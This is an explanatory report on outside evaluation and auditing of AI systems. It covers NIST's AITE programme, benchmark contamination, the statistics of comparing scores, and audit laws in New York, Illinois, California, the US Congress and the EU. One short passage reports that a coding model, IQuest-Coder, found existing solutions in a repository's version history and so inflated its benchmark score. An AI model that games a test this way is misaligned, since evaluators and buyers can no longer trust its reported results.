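On July 24, 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which extends the use of blind test data beyond faces. Organisations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task, and NIST tells them how leading models perform on it. Developers who submit models learn how their models compare with others on data none of the developers has trained on. In NIST's GenAI programme, by contrast, participants make the test material.

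NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tasks. In each one, the model receives text and an image and replies in text.

| Task | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | 641 | mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | detection cost function |

The third task most closely resembles an audit of a deployed classifier. A detection cost function combines misses and false alarms into one number, usually after weighting each by how serious it is and by how common real events are. If a missed fire counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, a model that raises more alarms can get the better score. None of the three scores compares groups of people, so AITE cannot yet show whether a product treats them equally.

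The programme is still very small. It started with results from one open-source model, listed only as "Example Model 1", and will accept very few further tests and models in its first phase. NIST hopes to run hundreds of tests eventually.

Entry is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out, and the leaderboard covers only the models that developers chose to enter. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* says that a result is not an endorsement. It warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though it adds that some generalisation may become possible once there are many datasets. A vendor could truthfully advertise a high score on genome images, but a hospital would learn little from it about how the model reads X-rays.

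### Agreements with government institutes

Governments also test general-purpose models under agreements with their developers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does this testing. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in addition to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models with their developers' cooperation and, like CAISI, is funded by taxpayers.

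These agreements can give testers access to a model before its release, which an outsider with an API key does not have. But CAISI focuses on national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so its work provides little evidence about errors in a CV screener or a face analyser.

Hatheway argues that CAISI is not independent of the industry, because its agreements are voluntary and it describes itself as the industry's main contact in government. The objection is fair with regard to access, since a developer that dislikes the results could stop cooperating, which gives CAISI a reason to avoid conflict. However, companies do not pay for the tests, and Hatheway gives no example of CAISI softening a finding.

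The two institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Australia and Kenya. Its *Best Practice* advises outside testers to decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, to inspect the test items, and to check a sample of automated grades against human judgement.

### Private and academic benchmarks

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, gets access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Hatheway notes that it also receives computing credits from the companies it works with. The companies therefore provide both the models and some of the resources for testing them.

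Epoch AI, another nonprofit, relies largely on grants and runs public benchmarks on models after their release. But OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems. This access gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, though it does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems.

Companies now produce more of the benchmarks that developers advertise than universities do. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected 231 benchmarks from announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of the benchmarks' authors, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. Among benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created.

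### Does publishing results improve products?

The best-known evidence comes from *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the follow-up to Gender Shades. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same parliamentary portraits through the three products from the first audit and two others, from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Product | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
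|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 8.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 6.6 |

All three companies named in the first audit improved, most of all on the group the audit had highlighted. The two companies it had not named did worse in 2018 than any of the three. This is what one would expect if bad publicity had pushed the named companies to fix their products.

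But nobody tested Amazon's and Kairos's products on these portraits in 2017. The products may have improved just as much from a worse starting point, or not at all. A 2017 figure for each would make the comparison far stronger.

The difference between named and unnamed companies is also less clear than it looks. Of the 271 darker-skinned women in the portraits, the product from IBM, a named company, misclassified 46, and the product from Kairos, an unnamed one, misclassified 61. If the two results are treated as independent, that gap of 15 could be due to chance. The product from Amazon, also unnamed, misclassified 85, which is clearly more than IBM's.

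The retest used the same portraits as the first audit, so the named companies knew what kind of images to expect and could have improved on official portraits without improving as much on customers' photographs. A new set of portraits would have tested this better. Even so, a fall from 34.5% to 4.1% within about 15 months is hard to dismiss, and publicity probably contributed to it. NIST also reports that some developers have reduced differences between groups since its 2019 study, but this does not show that the study caused the reductions.

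### When models have seen the test

A benchmark score is misleading if the model has already been exposed to the questions. Researchers call this contamination, and it can be accidental. *Questionable practices ML* lists several forms, from training on a large collection of web pages that includes the test set to putting test items into the model's instructions.

Suppose a model gets 80% of new questions right and 98% of questions that were in its training data. If a fifth of a benchmark's questions were in its training data, its score is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 98% = 83.6%. The extra 3.6 points could put it ahead of a better model.

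Answers can also leak during the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the model IQuest-Coder found existing solutions in the version history of the software it was supposed to repair. Its score attracted wide attention before anyone noticed the leak.

A standing programme can keep its test items secret and generate new ones for each round, but a new set may be easier or harder than the last. To separate a change in the model from a change in the test, the programme can run some older models on the new items or reuse a secret set of items in every round.

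Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Baack and colleagues cite a review of Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark of expert questions. The review found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it covered. Outsiders could find these errors only because they could read the questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after the review. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reports an estimate that 5% of benchmarks could have serious flaws. A programme with blind data therefore needs a few trusted outsiders to check its labels.

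### The same test under different settings

Two companies can report scores on the same benchmark without having run the same test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 post by someone who had written OpenAI's critique of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, traces how developers used its 500 programming tasks:

- Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's reasoning mode.
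- For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials. For Opus 4.7, it averaged five trials with reasoning at its maximum.
- OpenAI used 477 tasks from o3-mini onwards and averaged four trials for that model.
- Google averaged ten trials for Gemini 3.

OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark, and newer models have replaced all of these, but the example shows how much a score can depend on the settings. A model that solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks could score anywhere from 76.3% on all 500, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, to 80.9%, if it solved them all. Developers often advertise differences smaller than this 4.6-point range.

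More computing time can also raise a score. According to flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in June 2026 that models solved harder tasks when they could write more text and make more attempts. Similarly, a classifier's score can depend on its cut-off, as with the deepfake detectors in VendorBench-100.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way, but allows the instructions and settings to vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. A customer who will use the default settings needs a different test from a government that wants to know the most harm a model could do. A programme can run both tests and label them clearly.

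Developers also choose which scores to advertise. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2% of the benchmarks in their collection were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared with just one model. Even the most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements they analysed. Developers disagreed about what some tests measured. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it as a coding test. The study did not cover technical documents, which may contain more scores that readers can compare.

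### Is 92% better than 90%?

Suppose a face analyser gets 90% of 500 test items right. If the items are a random sample of those it might face, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 2.6 percentage points.

If one product scores 90% and a rival scores 92% on separate samples of 500, the two-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The rival is not clearly better, because the true difference could be anything from 1.5 points in the first product's favour to 5.5 in the rival's.

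Scores on small benchmarks have wider margins of error. Epoch AI tested one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, using different instructions and settings. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the differences were not statistically significant.

If both products answered the same 500 items, the auditor can compare them item by item. Only the items that one product got right and the other got wrong help to show which product is more accurate. The table shows two ways the scores could be 90% and 92%.

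| | Errors mostly shared | Errors mostly different |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 445 | 420 |
| Only the first product right | 5 | 30 |
| Only the rival right | 15 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 35 | 10 |
| 95% interval for the rival's lead | 0.3 to 3.7 points | −1.3 to 5.3 points |

In the first case, the rival won 15 of the 20 disagreements, which is fairly good evidence that it is better. In the second, it won 40 of 70, which could easily be due to chance. The paired comparison is more precise only when the products tend to fail on the same items.

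The uncertainty also depends on what the score is meant to describe. The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all the items that could have been in it. If each product always gives the same answer to the same item, the rival is certainly better on these 500 items, since it got ten more right. The margins above apply to the broader claim about similar items.

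Repeating a test reduces only some of the uncertainty. If a model's answers vary between trials, averaging 25 trials instead of five gives a more precise score on the benchmark, but it doesn't reduce the chance that the 500 items happened to suit that model.

Keller and colleagues estimate the broader accuracy with a statistical model that takes the difficulty of each item into account. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer are

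ability of the AI model + easiness of the item,

where the easiness varies at random from item to item. Fitting this to many AI models at once shows which items are hard and how much of the variation in scores comes from the items. The researchers tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that do not use regression.

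These calculations still assume that the new items are similar to the old ones. A statistical model fitted to passport photographs cannot be used to estimate the error rate on blurred security camera images. The items must also be independent, and they are not if many of the 500 faces belong to the same people.

A programme that keeps its test items secret can still publish the number of items on which each pair of products disagreed. Buyers could then compare the products more precisely.

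## Laws and proposals for outside assessment

Most standing test programmes, including NIST's, are voluntary, but several jurisdictions have passed laws since 2021 that make outside assessment compulsory. Most of the laws and bills of 2026 concern only the largest general-purpose models and mainly provide for checks on whether a developer follows its own safety plan. Few require anyone to measure a product's errors repeatedly.

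### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, and it is the only one of these laws on AI products with a record to study. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

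The employer or the software's vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the software, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either.

For each group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a filter passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor reports these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For the many products that give scores instead of a pass or fail, the "selection rate" is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

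A ratio based on the median score can hide a large gap between groups among the top scorers. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 55% of one and 45% of the other score above the median. The ratio of those rates is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, it might take 13% of the first group and 7% of the second, a ratio of 0.54, but the official figure would still be 0.82.

The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Auditors normally use records of real applicants. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the city's rules allow test data instead, as long as the summary explains how the data were generated and obtained. Generated CVs could therefore be part of an official audit.

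Few employers have posted audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion based on other factors. A company whose recruiters also read the CVs can often conclude that it is exempt. An employer that expects an embarrassing ratio has an extra reason to reach that conclusion, so the published audits probably look better than a full set would.

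The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints, but had received only two about such software since enforcement began. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, three quarters were misdirected. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

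Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They heard that auditors struggled to get data and that people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, concludes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law seems too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do.

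### Illinois: yearly audits of the largest developers

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. It is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, summarise the act in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

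The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

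From January 1, 2028, at the earliest, each company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following its own plan, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

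Ordinary classifiers fall far below the threshold. Training ResNet-50, the image classifier that Sivakumar and colleagues used as a surrogate, takes very roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 30 million times fewer than the threshold. A CV screener built on a frontier model does not get an audit either. The model's developer may need an audit, but that audit would examine catastrophic risks, not whether the screener gives lower scores to applicants with Black names.

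New York State's legislature passed a similar audit requirement for frontier developers, but according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), it was dropped from the law during negotiations that the industry strongly influenced. A newer bill in the State Senate would have each developer hire an outside verifier to check whether the developer follows its own plan.

### California: standards and a register

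California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing on September 9, 2026. As Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with rules on their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as especially qualified.

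This account of SB 813 relies on a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), so the bill's final text may differ. A seven-member commission would write minimum standards, which test whether an AI system meets existing state law, and advanced standards, which test whether it goes well beyond that. The recognised organisations would apply the advanced standards. The commission would publish its standards, but the analysis mentions no general duty to publish audit results.

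The bill defines AI broadly enough to include face analysers, moderation filters and CV screeners. But it does not require companies to have audits, set an interval between audits, or make a company liable merely for missing a standard. A company that wanted an audit would presumably pay for it. The main incentive to get one may be its use in court. Under the committee's amendments, an audit would be relevant but not conclusive evidence when someone sues over harm caused by an AI system.

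The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a commission of seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and everything else. The committee's amendments require the commission to consult outside experts and to follow existing auditing standards where practicable, but do not enlarge it. This should help, although the quality of the standards will depend on which experts have time to take part.

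Another California bill, AB 1018, would go further for ordinary classifiers. It would require developers of systems that make or support "consequential decisions" about people to hire independent auditors. The auditors would check compliance with the bill, and a public summary would follow. The bill was awaiting a vote in the state Senate in July 2026.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same 10²⁶ threshold for models and has two levels of outside assessment.

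Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would count as "large". They would hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published plan. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted report.

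"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would judge whether the developer's plan and safeguards are adequate, and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, making it harder for the developer to get findings softened before officials see them.

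Checking whether safeguards are adequate is a stronger test than checking whether a company keeps its promises, but the proposed standard for adequacy is loose. It treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage has an expected damage of $10 million, which a popular product's benefits could easily exceed. Officials would have to decide whether the standard permits this kind of arithmetic.

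The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would displace state laws on frontier developers, including the Illinois audit requirement. The bill would preserve state rules for companies that deploy or use AI, so New York City's hiring law would probably remain in force.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on July 23, with no later action as of early September. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senate negotiations over a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by late September.

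Earlier that month, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to senators asking for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies (ARI, 2026). The coalition also wanted states to keep the right to go further, which the FRONTIER Act would largely take away for frontier models.

On September 29 the White House released a voluntary accord in which AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points open.

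### European rules

The EU's AI Act is the law most relevant to ordinary classifiers. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include CV screeners and face analysers that infer emotions or protected characteristics such as ethnicity. Among other things, these systems must be suitably accurate, and their developers must examine the training data for bias. These requirements have not yet taken effect.

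The Act lets providers of CV screeners assess their own products. Many biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, approved by a national authority. But if official technical standards exist and the provider has followed them fully, it can assess a biometric system itself instead.

A notified body, paid by the provider, reviews the provider's documents and quality controls, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. A certificate lasts up to four years, with periodic checks of the quality controls during that time, and a substantial change to the product requires a new assessment. The provider registers the product in an EU database but does not have to publish the notified body's report.

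The Act treats powerful general-purpose models separately. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, which requires independent assessment in certain situations, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. One exception is for companies that have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the Commission's AI Office held on what evaluators' qualifications and independence should involve.

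Moderation filters are not on the high-risk list, but the Digital Services Act covers those on the largest platforms. Each of these platforms must pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year and publish the report. It must also publish indicators of how accurate its automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. The platform calculates these figures itself, so their value depends on how closely the auditor examines them.

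### What the industry and its critics propose

Some of the largest developers now support compulsory audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of this kind.

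Anthropic published its own proposal in June, and the committee analysis of SB 813 quotes the proposal's main terms. Under the proposal, an independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating where it disagrees. Anthropic also suggests government or pooled funding, so evaluators would not depend on any single developer.

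The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment. Outsiders can check a developer's own safety findings, test the same conclusions with a different method, or supplement the developer's staff when it needs more people or special expertise. For a face analyser, they would rerun the company's test, test the analyser on newly generated faces, or help the company build its test. A company could truthfully call all three third-party work, but outsiders who help build a test are not independently checking the product.

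In January 2026, advocates of "frontier AI auditing" proposed a scale with four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors work for a limited time with limited access and have to take some of the company's statements on trust. At the highest, they verify its claims continuously, with methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Publishing an audit's level would let readers see how much the auditors could check. However, the scale is meant for companies like OpenAI, and few vendors of ordinary classifiers could afford its upper levels.

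More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on frontier companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. The evaluators would keep full editorial control. Their organisations could not have other significant business with the companies or accept payment that depends on the findings.

### Do qualified auditors exist?

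*Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), by the trade association NetChoice, makes the main industry case against compulsory audits. It argues that no recognised standards, methods or certified auditors exist for frontier model safety, so companies could be fined up to $3 million for failing to do something impossible. NetChoice asked Illinois to drop the requirement or first study whether such audits are feasible.

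NYU Stern replies that the law allows until 2028 to develop audit methods, and that a legal requirement will create demand for auditors. It adds that the audit is modest because it checks whether a company follows its own plan. An auditor can compare a company's records with its promises without first settling how to measure whether a model is dangerous.

This is a good answer to the claim that the audits are impossible, but it implies that they will show little. NYU Stern also notes that some companies' plans are too vague to audit, with phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input". The Illinois law could make plans vaguer, because a company that promises little has less to violate. The FRONTIER Act would address the problem by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the plans.

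NetChoice's objection is weaker for ordinary classifiers. Researchers have measured the error rates of face analysers and moderation filters for years, and NIST routinely does so for face recognition. Regulators would not have to invent the method, though they would still have to choose the test data and the acceptable error rates.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

In nearly all of these schemes, the company being assessed hires the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to letting companies choose their own assessors and proposes a central body to accredit and fund the assessors. Tech Policy Press warns that many assessors are small organisations, so they risk depending on the companies they evaluate.

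Banning fees that depend on an audit's result removes only the most obvious conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor has three clients, each paying $2 million a year. None of these fees depends on a favourable report, but a client unhappy with its report can hire someone else the next year, and the auditor would lose a third of its income. Replacing that client would be difficult because there are so few frontier developers.

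The Digital Services Act has stricter rules. An auditor must not have provided other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, must agree not to provide them for 12 months afterwards, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The FRONTIER Act's licences could also discourage leniency, because a verification organisation could lose its licence if the models it verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act.

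In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises gaps in the AI Evaluator Forum's detailed standard for independence. The standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and the standard allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also hesitate to criticise a company that could refuse access next time. Bak-Coleman shows that the standard permits serious conflicts of interest, but does not show that any such conflict has changed a published result.

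The most direct remedy would be to pool audit funding and have a neutral body assign auditors, because a company could then no longer punish an auditor by hiring a different one. The company could still make access difficult, so the law would also need to guarantee it. Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act require frontier developers to give auditors access.

A useful assessment needs more than independence. CDT (2025) recommends that assessors first define their goals, then ask how independent and how specific the assessment must be to meet them. They should disclose their methods, assumptions and which version of the system they examined. CDT also warns against pursuing specificity at the expense of broader questions. New York City's law, for example, defines its impact ratio precisely, but the law covers only some employers and the ratio does not measure whether the software can recognise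 a good candidate.

CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it remains hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. CDT fears that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect the most people, or protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, a company might answer complaints about biased results by citing an assessment that found no problems with its paperwork.

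### Following a plan and measuring errors

Suppose the maker of a face analyser promises to test each new version on 1,000 photographs and release it only if the error rate is below 10%. An auditor who checks compliance would read the test records to confirm that every released version had an error rate below 10%. The company would pass even if all the photographs were well-lit portraits, or if the product got 5% of men and 14% of women wrong. An auditor who measured errors would choose the photographs, run the product and report the error rate for each group.

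A compliance audit can still expose a company that skipped its tests or ignored the results, which no outsider could discover through an API. If the plan sets specific limits for each group and requires a suitable test set, the audit can also enforce a good error rate. But none of the laws or bills on frontier models requires a plan to include such limits for ordinary classifiers.

The table compares what the outside assessor checks in each scheme and which ordinary classifiers it covers.

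| Scheme | What the assessor checks | How often | Ordinary classifiers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | selection rates by group | within a year before use | hiring software, if the employer relies on it heavily |
| Illinois SB 315 | compliance with the law and the company's plan | yearly, from 2028 | none |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | standards still to be written | no fixed interval in the July text | potentially all, but voluntary |
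| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | compliance with the company's plan | yearly | none |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | also whether safeguards are adequate | at least every six months | none |
| EU AI Act | legal requirements, including accuracy | certificate lasts up to four years | some biometric systems; CV screeners assess themselves |
| EU Digital Services Act | the platform's legal duties | yearly | moderation filters on very large platforms |

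Only New York City's law requires regular outside audits of how a classifier treats different groups, and the auditors measure selection rates, not errors. If a vendor updates its CV screener every month, a yearly audit covers at most one of the year's 12 versions.

A private scheme described by Desai comes closer to repeated testing. The scheme, offered jointly by the American accountants' association AICPA and a company called AIUC, combines a review of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. It is voluntary and tests agents rather than classifiers, but a law could require quarterly tests of a face analyser.

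Many commercial classifiers fall outside all the compulsory schemes. A US bank that buys a deepfake detector, for example, cannot rely on any of these laws to make the vendor prove its advertised accuracy. The bank's contract has to give it the right to test the product and to retest it after each update.
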